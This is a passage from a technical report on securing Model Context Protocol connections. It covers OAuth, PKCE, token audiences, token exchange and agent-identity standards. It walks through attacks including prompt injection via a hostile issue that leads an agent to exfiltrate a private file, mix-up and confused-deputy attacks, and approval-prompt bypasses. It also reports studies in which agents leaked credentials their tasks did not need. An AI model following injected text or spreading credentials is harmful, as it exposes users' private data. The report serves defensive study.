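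Discovery also puts the client at risk, because the tool server supplies the addresses that the client fetches. A hostile server could supply the address of a machine inside the client's network to make the client send requests that an outsider could not. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance recommends that clients require HTTPS, block private network addresses and apply the same rules to redirects.

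### Identifying the client

The authorisation server must also identify the program requesting access. In traditional OAuth, as Parecki (2025) describes, a developer registers the program on a website and receives an ID and a secret. This works well for one central service, but an MCP client may connect to many servers whose operators have never heard of it.

MCP's preferred solution for such cases is a client metadata document, which the client's developer publishes at an HTTPS address. The address is also the client's ID:

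```json
{
  "client_id": "https://triage.example.net/client.json",
  "client_name": "Issue triage agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorisation server to check that the `client_id` matches the document's address exactly. The server must also check that the redirect address in each login request, to which it will send the result, is on the document's list. An attacker who copies the triage client's ID therefore can't have the result sent to another website.

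The attacker could still use a program on the maintainer's machine. Any program there could use the triage client's ID and listen for the result at `127.0.0.1`, which always refers to the machine itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that metadata documents cannot prevent this on their own. It requires authorisation servers to display the host name of the redirect address, and recommends an extra warning when all the redirect addresses are local.

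An attacker can also publish a metadata document with a familiar `client_name`, because the client supplies its own name. The domain in the client's ID is harder to fake, and an authorisation server can accept only domains it trusts.

### The proof key and the user's consent

Before it opens the maintainer's browser, the client generates a random secret v, called the verifier, and computes a challenge c from it:

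c = BASE64URL(SHA-256(v))

BASE64URL writes the hash in characters that are safe in a web address. The client keeps v and sends c with the login request, whose main fields are shown here without the usual encoding:

```
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?client_id=https://triage.example.net/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &resource=https://issues.example.com/mcp
  &scope=issues:read
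  &state=m4Kz81
  &code_challenge=<c>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The maintainer logs in and sees a page for approving or refusing the triage agent's request to read issues. If the maintainer approves, the login service sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with an authorisation code, which the client can exchange once for a token.

The client first checks that the reply contains the same random `state` value as its request. Without this check, an attacker could start a login and trick the client into accepting its result. The client then sends the code and v to the login service, which computes SHA-256(v) and compares it with c. Someone who intercepted the code but does not have v cannot exchange it. This method is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). A client must refuse to continue if the authorisation server's description does not list support for PKCE.

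### Checking who issued the code

Clients that use several authorisation servers face a mix-up attack, which a proof key does not prevent. Suppose the agent also connects to a translation server whose operator runs a hostile authorisation server. When the client starts a login with the hostile server, that server forwards the maintainer's browser to the company's login service. The maintainer sees a genuine page and approves the request, so the login service returns a genuine code. But because the client started this login with the hostile server, it would send that server both the code and v, which the server could then exchange for a token.

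The July 2026 revision requires the client to record the expected issuer before it opens the browser. If the reply contains an `iss` value, which identifies the authorisation server that produced it, the client must compare that value with the recorded issuer before sending the code anywhere. Here the client expected the hostile server, but the `iss` value is `https://login.example.com`, so the client rejects the reply. The strings must match exactly, so an extra slash at the end makes the check fail.

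Authorisation servers should include `iss` in their replies, but they do not have to yet. The client is required to reject a reply without it only if the expected server's description states that the server sends it. In a mix-up attack, the expected server is the hostile one, and it can leave that statement out. The maintainer is therefore protected only if the honest login service sends `iss`. According to the specification, a future revision is expected to make `iss` compulsory.

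Once the client has a token, it includes the token in every HTTP request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: issues.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
```

The client adds this header after the model generates the tool call, so the token does not need to enter the model's context. An instruction hidden in an issue cannot make the model reveal a token that is outside its context, but it can still lead the model to propose calls that use the token.

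### A token sent to the wrong server

In the login request, the client uses the `resource` field to name the server where it intends to use the token. The client repeats the field when it exchanges the code for the token, and the authorisation server can then bind the token to the named server, called the token's audience.

Suppose the issue server and the translation server both use the company's login service. The translation server receives a token from the agent, and its operator tries to use that token to read the company's issues. Many authorisation servers issue tokens as signed records, and this one might contain:

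```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maintainer-17",
  "aud": "https://translate.example.org/mcp",
  "scope": "text:translate"
}
```

The signature is genuine and `sub` correctly identifies the maintainer, but the issue server must still reject the token because `aud`, the audience, names a different server. Without this check, any server the maintainer connected to could impersonate them on the others.

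The check does not help if the client sends a token to the wrong server, the flaw that Yang and colleagues reported in the official Python kit. If the translation server received the issue server's token this way, it could use the token on the issue server, where the audience would be correct. MCP therefore also forbids clients from sending a server any token that did not come from that server's own authorisation server. In the example, both servers use the same login service, so this rule would not be enough and the client would also have to keep each server's tokens separate.

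Audience binding also depends on the authorisation server. Clients must always send the `resource` field, but some authorisation servers do not support it. An MCP server that receives a token without an audience must confirm in another way that the token was meant for it.

### Why servers may not pass tokens on

The issue server may need to call another service, such as the programming interface (API) of the site that hosts the repositories. To do so, it must act as an OAuth client of the hosting site and get a separate token from that site's authorisation server. Forwarding the token it received from the agent would be easier, but MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

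The Model Context Protocol project gives several reasons:

- If the hosting site accepts tokens meant for the issue server, the audience check no longer separates the two services. A token stolen from one also works on the other.
- The client could take its token directly to the hosting site and bypass any limits that the issue server applies, such as a maximum number of requests.
- The hosting site's logs may attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
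- The hosting site may assume that the issue server has already checked the token when it has only forwarded it.

A server that starts as a simple relay may later need its own security controls, which are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the beginning.

### The consent flaw in proxy servers

Giving a server its own token does not always prevent misuse of a user's consent. An MCP proxy server gives clients access to another company's API, often using a single fixed client ID with that company. If the proxy also lets unknown clients register automatically, an attacker may be able to use consent that the user gave for a different client.

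Suppose the issue server is such a proxy for the hosting site. The official guidance describes the attack in general terms:

1. The maintainer connects the triage agent through the proxy and approves access on the hosting site. The site stores a cookie in the maintainer's browser to record consent for the proxy's ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
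3. The maintainer follows a link from the attacker, which starts a login for the new client.
4. The hosting site finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's ID and skips its consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the hosting site's API as the maintainer.

A proof key does not help, because the attacker's client started the login and generated the verifier.

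The proxy is a confused deputy because it uses the maintainer's consent for a client that the maintainer never approved. The hosting site can't detect the difference because it receives the same client ID in both cases.

The proxy can fix this by asking for consent itself before it sends the browser to the hosting site. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and show a consent page for any other client. The page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also reject any redirect address that differs from the registered one.

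The proxy keeps a random `state` value in a cookie or session so that it can recognise the reply from the hosting site. It must not set this value until the user has approved the client. Otherwise, an attacker could use a crafted link to skip the consent page and still get a reply that the proxy would accept.

A list of approved clients cannot stop prompt injection, because a sentence in an issue has no client ID to check.

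### Asking for more access

A token's scopes are the permissions it carries. In the example, the issue server's first refusal specified the scope `issues:read`, and the client requested only that. If a refusal specifies no scopes, the client requests all those listed in the server's metadata, which are supposed to be the minimum for basic use.

When the triage agent first tries to post a comment, its token is valid but does not cover the action:

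```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="comments:write",
  resource_metadata="https://issues.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The client can then request a new token, a process known as step-up authorisation. Let S be the set of scopes it has requested so far and R the set that the server now requires. The client requests

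S′ = S ∪ R = {issues:read, comments:write}.

If the client requested only `comments:write`, the new token might no longer let it read issues. The server should name all the scopes the operation needs, so that the user does not have to approve them one at a time. The client should retry the call only a few times.

Starting with few scopes limits what an attacker can do through a deceived agent. Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub's tools could not have reached private data if the token had lacked access to private repositories. But step-up authorisation only adds scopes, so a token that starts with little access may have a lot by the end of a long run.

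A stranger's text can also trigger a request for more access. If an instruction in issue 41 leads the model to propose reading a private file, the issue server will require the scope `files:read`, and the maintainer may see a consent page. The page will correctly name the triage agent and the permission, but it won't show that the request began with a stranger's text. A maintainer who expects the agent to consult files may well approve the request.

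### How the rules changed

MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on the same machine, and its authorisation rules developed over five revisions. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first four revisions.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirements for remote servers |
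| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with proof keys for connections over HTTP; automatic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers publish which authorisation servers they use; clients name the intended server, and servers check the audience |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred; automatic registration kept mainly as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer; credentials tied to the authorisation server that issued them; automatic registration deprecated |

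Before June 2025, a client could fall back on default addresses such as `/authorize` and `/token`, according to Descope, a company that sells login software. The server's published metadata replaced these defaults.

Automatic registration, officially Dynamic Client Registration, let a client send its name and redirect addresses to an authorisation server and receive an ID immediately. This suited the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because nobody had to register each client by hand. However, an attacker could register just as easily, and the authorisation server could not check whether the new ID belonged to a particular website or company. The MCP project's proposal for metadata documents based trust on the client's domain instead of an earlier registration.

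The change affects how a client stores its credentials. If an issue server switches to a new authorisation server, a client that registered with the old one must register again and not reuse its old ID and secret. A client with a metadata document can keep its ID, because any authorisation server can fetch the document.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) said in its July 2026 release announcement that it would remove automatic registration in a future version. Its policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The replacement is not yet finished as a general OAuth standard. Parecki and Smith (2026) published another working draft of it, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, also in July.

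The July revision also made clients responsible for combining their existing permissions (scopes) with any new ones a server asks for. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had recommended that servers repeat the existing permissions in their requests. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation in the July revision and notes that none is a fundamentally new concept. OAuth deployments had used these methods for years, but an MCP client needs them more because it may deal with many unrelated authorisation servers.

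### How many servers use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues conducted the largest study of how public MCP servers handle authentication. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, then contacted each one and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. In a random sample of 100, two reviewers found one that was not an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
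|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers they examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer database that exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

These figures count network addresses, not separate services. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and removed 387 as duplicates, so the full count probably includes many more duplicates. The search engines may also have missed servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for other sites.

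A small study by Sohail (2026), *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, suggests that this could matter. Sohail reached 76 servers from two public registries in June 2025, and 65 of them were on the network of one such provider, Cloudflare. Of the 56 servers on the hosting platform Smithery, 53 required authentication, compared with only 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Open servers may therefore make up a smaller share of the servers people find through registries than they do in Zhou and colleagues' count. Sohail also points out that a login requirement prevents outsiders from scanning a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

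A server without OAuth may still require authentication. In a more recent scan, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though some of these used fixed tokens or API keys. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all found 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

Servers that use OAuth often implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them in detail and found at least one flaw in each.

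| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Any client can register any redirect address | 114 |
| Login works without a proof key, or with a weakened one | 81 |
| The consent page does not show the redirect address | 72 |
| Login accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| An authorisation code works more than once | 6 |

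The study covered only servers that supported automatic registration, so the results may not apply to other OAuth servers. The most common flaw is close to how open registration is meant to work, and an attacker still has to persuade a user to approve the login. The missing proof keys are a clearer failure, because MCP had required clients to use them since March 2025. Attackers could combine such flaws to take over accounts. The study led to nine entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

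A server can also complete a login correctly but then fail to link the resulting authorisation to the right caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 servers with a program that follows each tool call through the code to any sensitive operation and looks for an authorisation check on the way. It found that 46.4% of the servers either lacked authorisation or saved it and reused it for later calls, but the figure does not separate the two. If the issue server had either flaw, another program that could reach it might act with the maintainer's permissions without its own token.

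The July 2026 revision makes it especially important to identify the caller on every request. Since the protocol no longer has sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, such as a workflow number, for the client to send back. The official guidance forbids servers to accept this identifier as proof of who is calling. It recommends that they store the data under the user identity given in the token, so that a stranger who guesses the identifier cannot use it.

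### What a valid token proves

When the issue server accepts a token, it has confirmed that an authorisation server it trusts issued the token for use with the issue server, that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the request. If every step of the login worked, the maintainer also approved the client's access at some point. The issue server has not confirmed that the request came from that client, because anyone who steals the token can use it. The MCP specification therefore recommends short-lived tokens.

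The maintainer approved access in general, not each later call. Suppose the maintainer has granted all three scopes and asks the agent to deal with issue 41, which contains a hostile instruction that the model follows:

| Request from the client | Token check | Text that led to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 41 | Passes | The maintainer's request |
| Read a private configuration file | Passes | The stranger's instruction |
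| Post the file's contents in a public comment | Passes | The stranger's instruction |

The maintainer might also ask the agent to read the same configuration file. The client would send the same tool name, arguments and type of token, so the issue server could not distinguish that request from the one the stranger prompted. To treat them differently, the host would have to check what prompted each call before sending it.

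The token identifies the maintainer, whose access the agent is using, but not the author of the content the server returns. The stranger who wrote issue 41 logged in to the hosting site separately. The issue server may include the stranger's account name in its result, but the agent's token would still be valid if that name were missing or wrong.

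## Acting for a user across several services

If a token names only the user, a service cannot determine whether the user or an agent sent the request. The problem gets worse when one service calls another, because each service has only the token it receives. OAuth has a way to name the agent as well as the user, but services don't have to use it.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. With impersonation, the program gets some or all of the user's rights, and any service that receives the token treats the program as the user. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token names both the user and the program.

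Suppose the triage agent reads a private file on the site that hosts the company's repositories. With impersonation, the main claims in its token (the statements the token makes) might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com/api",
  "sub": "maintainer-17",
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

With delegation, the token also has an `act` claim, which names the actor:

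```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com/api",
  "sub": "maintainer-17",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": { "sub": "https://triage.example.net/client.json" }
}
```

Both tokens carry the same permission, but only the second lets the hosting site distinguish the agent from the maintainer. The site can then record that the agent read the file, or block agents from files that the maintainer may open in person. If a stranger's issue leads the agent to read the file, neither token identifies the stranger, and with the first token the site's log attributes the request to the maintainer.

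### Exchanging one token for another

The issue server may not forward the agent's token to the hosting site, because MCP forbids token passthrough. If the hosting site accepts tokens from the company's login service, the issue server can instead exchange the agent's token for a new one. It sends the login service a request like this, shown without the usual encoding:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
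resource=https://code.example.com/api
scope=files:read
subject_token=<the token the agent sent>
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=<the issue server's own token>
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The subject token represents the maintainer, and the actor token represents the issue server. The login service checks both and decides whether to issue a new token and whether to name the actor in it. If it names every party so far, the new token contains one `act` claim inside another:

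```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com/api",
  "sub": "maintainer-17",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://issues.example.com/mcp",
    "act": { "sub": "https://triage.example.net/client.json" }
  }
}
```

The outer claim identifies the issue server as the current actor, and the inner claim identifies the triage agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, the hosting site must base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The site therefore cannot use the fact that an agent started this request as grounds for refusing it. A company that wants to refuse such requests would have to do so at the login service, before the exchange.

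The login service can use another claim, `may_act`, to decide who may become an actor. If the maintainer's token contains a `may_act` claim naming the issue server, that claim is evidence that the server may act for the maintainer.

The exchange does not link the two tokens, so if the maintainer withdraws the agent's access, the new token may keep working until it expires. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scopes and lifetime of such tokens, and the token in their example lasts one minute.

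### Letting the company approve the connection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* also uses token exchange. Normally, each employee has to approve each MCP server. The extension moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. An administrator chooses which servers employees may use, based on their group, role or other conditions.

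Suppose the company runs the triage agent on its own machines and wants it to post a daily summary in a chat service. Another company operates the chat service, with its own MCP server and authorisation server. Once the administrator has approved the service, the connection works as follows:

1. The maintainer logs in to the agent through the company's login service. The agent's client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who logged in.
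2. The client sends the ID token back to the login service and asks for access to the chat service.
3. The login service checks the administrator's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.
4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the chat service's authorisation server, which checks it and returns an access token.
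5. The client uses the access token to call the chat server.

The maintainer takes part only in the first step and never sees a consent page for the chat service.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the document issued in step 3. Here its main claims would be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maintainer-17",
  "aud": "https://auth.chat.example.net",
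  "client_id": "https://triage.example.net/client.json",
  "resource": "https://chat.example.net/mcp",
  "scope": "messages:write"
}
```

The chat service's authorisation server must confirm that the ID-JAG is addressed to it and that the client presenting it is the one named in `client_id`. It then applies its own policy and can grant fewer permissions or refuse. Both companies therefore have to agree to the connection, but neither has to ask the maintainer. The client cannot reuse the ID-JAG with another service's authorisation server.

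Parecki and colleagues recommend this method only for clients that can keep a credential secret. Other clients should send the user to an ordinary consent page.

### Consequences of removing the consent page

The extension lets a company's administrators see and change all the connections in one place, and it makes employees less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. It also removes a series of consent pages that employees might have approved without reading.

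However, a consent page can also alert the user to an unexpected connection. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors*, Claude normally shows the user a "Connect" card when it calls a protected tool and the server asks for authorisation. With the extension, Claude instead gets a token in the background and retries the call. If an instruction in an issue prompted the first call to a server, the user would see no connection request, although the host could still ask for approval of the call itself. This makes it more important for the administrator to approve only the servers and permissions that employees need.

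An employee can also keep access for a time after it is revoked at the identity provider, although the Model Context Protocol documentation describes revocation as immediate across all clients. The identity provider can refuse to issue another ID-JAG, but it does not control access tokens that the chat service has already issued. In Parecki and colleagues' example, the access token lasts 24 hours.

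Shorter token lifetimes would reduce this delay with little inconvenience to users. Anthropic points out that users do not have to log in every hour when a token lasts an hour, because Claude also holds a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider, which it uses to request new assertions without involving the user.

The extension also does not ensure that the chat service can identify which agent is acting. The `client_id` claim identifies the client software, and one client could run several agents. Parecki and colleagues state that the client's identity cannot substitute for the actor's. They allow an ID-JAG to include an `act` claim, but leave future extensions to define how an identity provider should check an actor token and when it should add the claim.

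In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable. The Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies with compatible servers, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, Claude's support began as a beta and is now generally available. The extension is optional, and clients have to add support for it explicitly.

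### Where agent identity standards stand

Token exchange is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but the ID-JAG is still a draft. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it for development and can still change it. The May 2026 version was set to expire on 22 November. The ID-JAG builds on a more general draft for carrying identity and authorisation between organisations, on which the IETF (2026) invited final comments until 11 May. The MCP project declared its extension stable before the standard it depends on was finished.

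Another IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), deals specifically with agents. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The draft applies existing standards and does not define a new protocol. It combines OAuth with the work of WIMSE, an IETF group, which gives running programs their own identities. A working group has since adopted the document and replaced it with its own draft, according to the document's IETF page. WIMSE's separate draft on credentials for programs was in its last round of review within the group in July, according to the IETF minutes.

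Individuals have also published proposals that no working group had adopted at the time. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. The working copy gives each party its own field: `client_id` for the client's registration, `sub` for whoever authorised the action, and `act.sub` for the actor. This would fill the gap that the ID-JAG draft leaves.

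The IETF may also start a group on communication between agents. Participants at a July meeting supported forming one but not its proposed scope, according to *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

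The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. It recommends explicit delegation over impersonation, so that services can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

Agent2Agent, Google's 2025 protocol for communication between agents, relies on existing authentication methods. Each agent publishes an "agent card" listing the methods it accepts, such as API keys or OAuth. The calling agent gets a credential outside the protocol and sends it in an HTTP header. This authenticates the caller, but an authenticated agent can still pass on a stranger's instruction, as happened between the three CaMeL agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment.

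| Work | Responsible body | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | IETF | Final standard |
| MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization | MCP project | Final, as an optional extension |
| Agent2Agent | Linux Foundation | Published protocol |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF OAuth group | Draft |
| Identity and authorisation across organisations | IETF OAuth group | Draft, after final comments |
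| AI agent authentication and authorisation | IETF WIMSE group | Draft |
| Credentials for running programs | IETF WIMSE group | Draft, in late review |
| Actor profile for delegation | Individual author | Proposal |
| Agent identity and authorisation | NIST | Proposal, as a concept paper |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | OpenID Foundation | Final white paper, not a standard |

### Data that moves between authorised connections

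These standards cover each connection separately, so data can leak between services even if every service follows them. Suppose the triage agent has one token for reading repository files and another for posting in the chat service, both with the right audience and scopes. The agent reads a configuration file and posts a summary of the project's setup that includes a database password from the file. Each service receives only its own permitted request, so only the agent's host can detect that the password moved from one to the other.

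*MCPHunt*, a study by Li and colleagues, found such leaks without an attacker. The agents were given 147 tasks and access to eight MCP servers, for files, version control, a database, stored memories, fetching web pages, the time, shell commands and a browser. Five models did the tasks in workspaces containing different sets of fake credentials, in 3,615 runs overall. A program searched the arguments of later tool calls for credentials that the agent had already read.

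Li and colleagues separated tasks that required copying the credentials, such as duplicating a whole project, from those that did not, such as writing a report. With GPT-5.4, credentials spread in 81.0% of the 63 runs that required copying and in 13.5% of the 288 that did not. The second figure matters more for judging the agent, which could have completed those tasks without including the credentials. The table gives results for all five models in the workspaces with realistic credentials.

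| Model | Credentials spread, all tasks | Credentials spread when the task did not require it | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks but also spread credentials most often, so a developer who tests only task completion could choose the model that leaks the most.

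The data's route made an even larger difference than the choice of model. When GPT-5.4 copied information from a web page to a file, a database or stored memory, credentials spread in 74.4% of runs. The rate was 28.2% for exporting data from a database and 2.6% for writing a document based on files. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder because the browser returns the whole page as text. The agent can leave a password column out of a database query, but on a web page it has to find and remove the passwords itself.

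The study counts movement between tools and between locations on one server as well as between servers, and all its tasks were artificial, so these figures do not measure leaks between separate companies' services. The rates for tasks that did not require copying also include some prompts designed not to lead the agent towards credentials, which lowers them.

The program also looked only for exact copies of a credential or of a long enough part of one, so it missed sensitive information that the agent had reworded. When a language model reviewed 150 runs in which the program had found nothing, it flagged 8.0% for disclosing sensitive information, though none contained a complete credential.

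### Instructions and a filter on writes

Telling the agent not to spread credentials helped only when the instructions were specific. Li and colleagues tried a short privacy reminder, then rules for what to remove at each destination, and finally detailed instructions with examples. The table shows how often credentials spread in one of the workspaces, including in tasks that required copying.

| Model | No instructions | Short reminder | Rules for each destination | Detailed instructions |
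|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

With GPT-5.4, the detailed instructions reduced unnecessary copying from 13.9% to 0.3% of runs across all three workspaces, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With MiniMax-M2.7, the agent still spread credentials in more than a quarter of runs. A company that relies on instructions therefore needs to retest them whenever it changes models.

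Li and colleagues also tested a filter that did not depend on the model following instructions. It tracked the credentials the agent had read and blocked calls that would write them elsewhere. In 39 pairs of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all on tasks that copied from web pages, the filter reduced the leak rate from 79.5% to 51.3%. It had no clear effect on the number of tasks completed. The test was small, and the two sets of runs used different versions of the software, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The filter also missed many leaks even though it was looking for known strings.

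OAuth scopes could not have prevented the leak without also blocking the tasks, which required the agent to read from one place and write to another. Confidentiality labels could restrict the flow more precisely, provided the host kept them when passing data between servers.

### Why tokens do not record where content came from

The claims defined by token exchange and the ID-JAG identify users, clients, actors and services, and state what they may do. Neither defines a claim for the origin of content. The `act` claim most resembles a provenance record, since it can list every program that handled a request, but it does not list who wrote the text those programs read.

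A record of the content's origin would have to accompany each request. Adding a claim to the token would not be enough, because the client gets the token before it makes the calls and may use it for hundreds of them. The triage agent would send the chat service the same token whether it was posting a summary of the maintainer's notes or of issue 41.

The marks that SEP-1913 proposes for requests could do this if MCP adopted them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes audit records that link a user's intent to the delegation, the authorisation and the actions that followed. These records could help an investigator find a call that the user never intended, but identifying the stranger's text that led to it would also require a record of what the agent had read.

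## Checking each tool call against its origins and the user's request

A valid token does not identify whose text led to a tool call, but the agent's host can try to determine this before sending the call. The host then has the exact arguments, a record of what the agent has read, and the user's request, and it can still stop the call. An administrator who approves a server in advance, or a maintainer who grants an OAuth scope, must decide before the arguments are known. A check after the call is too late to prevent, for example, a comment from being posted publicly.

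### Asking the user

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Under the same optional guidance, hosts should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them, so that the user can notice if a call would leak data.

Microsoft's Agent Framework runs every tool without approval unless the developer requires it. Microsoft suggests requiring approval for tools that have side effects, return sensitive data, do something irreversible or affect many things at once. By these criteria, the triage agent should ask before posting a comment or reading a private file. With 40 new issues, the maintainer could face more than 40 approval requests.

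Many agents therefore let users approve future actions too. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve one action or grant a broader permission for the session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" option silently widens what the agent may do. If the maintainer chooses it to let the agent thank someone for a bug report, the permission also covers a later comment that contains a private file.

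### What an approval should be bound to

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval that protects the user. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, under which the code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

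Common designs fail one condition or the other. If the user approves by typing "yes" in the agent's own chat, anyone who can write in that chat can approve. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the user approves a description that may differ from the call. An approval that names only a session or a tool doesn't restrict the call's arguments.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, on a separate machine from the agent, that meets both conditions:

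1. The gateway converts the proposed call into a standard description of the tool, its arguments and the context, and computes a hash of it.
2. It generates the prompt from that description. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a challenge that contains the hash.
4. The gateway executes the stored call once. A call with different arguments would have a different hash and need a new approval.

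They also examined how ten existing agent runtimes handle approval. A tool call could be changed between approval and execution in four of the eight runtimes where they could test this. An agent could make an unlimited number of approval requests in one run in all seven runtimes where they could measure this.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers, with no human participants. When the models read the agent's description of each call, they caught 30% of attacks. With the gateway's prompt, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Using the phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's machine. A simulated human approver still gave in to repeated requests in 45% to 60% of trials.

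An exact description of a call may still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be somewhere other than in the action. A maintainer who reads a proposed comment about deployment settings may not realise that one line comes from a private file. A host that traces arguments to their sources could add this to the prompt:

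```
Post a public comment on issue 41
Text: "The export job runs on build-7 with the token ..."
Sources: issue 41 (outside author), config/deploy.yml (private)
```

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the permission prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

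Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts. But the artificial setting was the same throughout, so it doesn't easily explain such a large drop over a session.

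Approval prompts make careful review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

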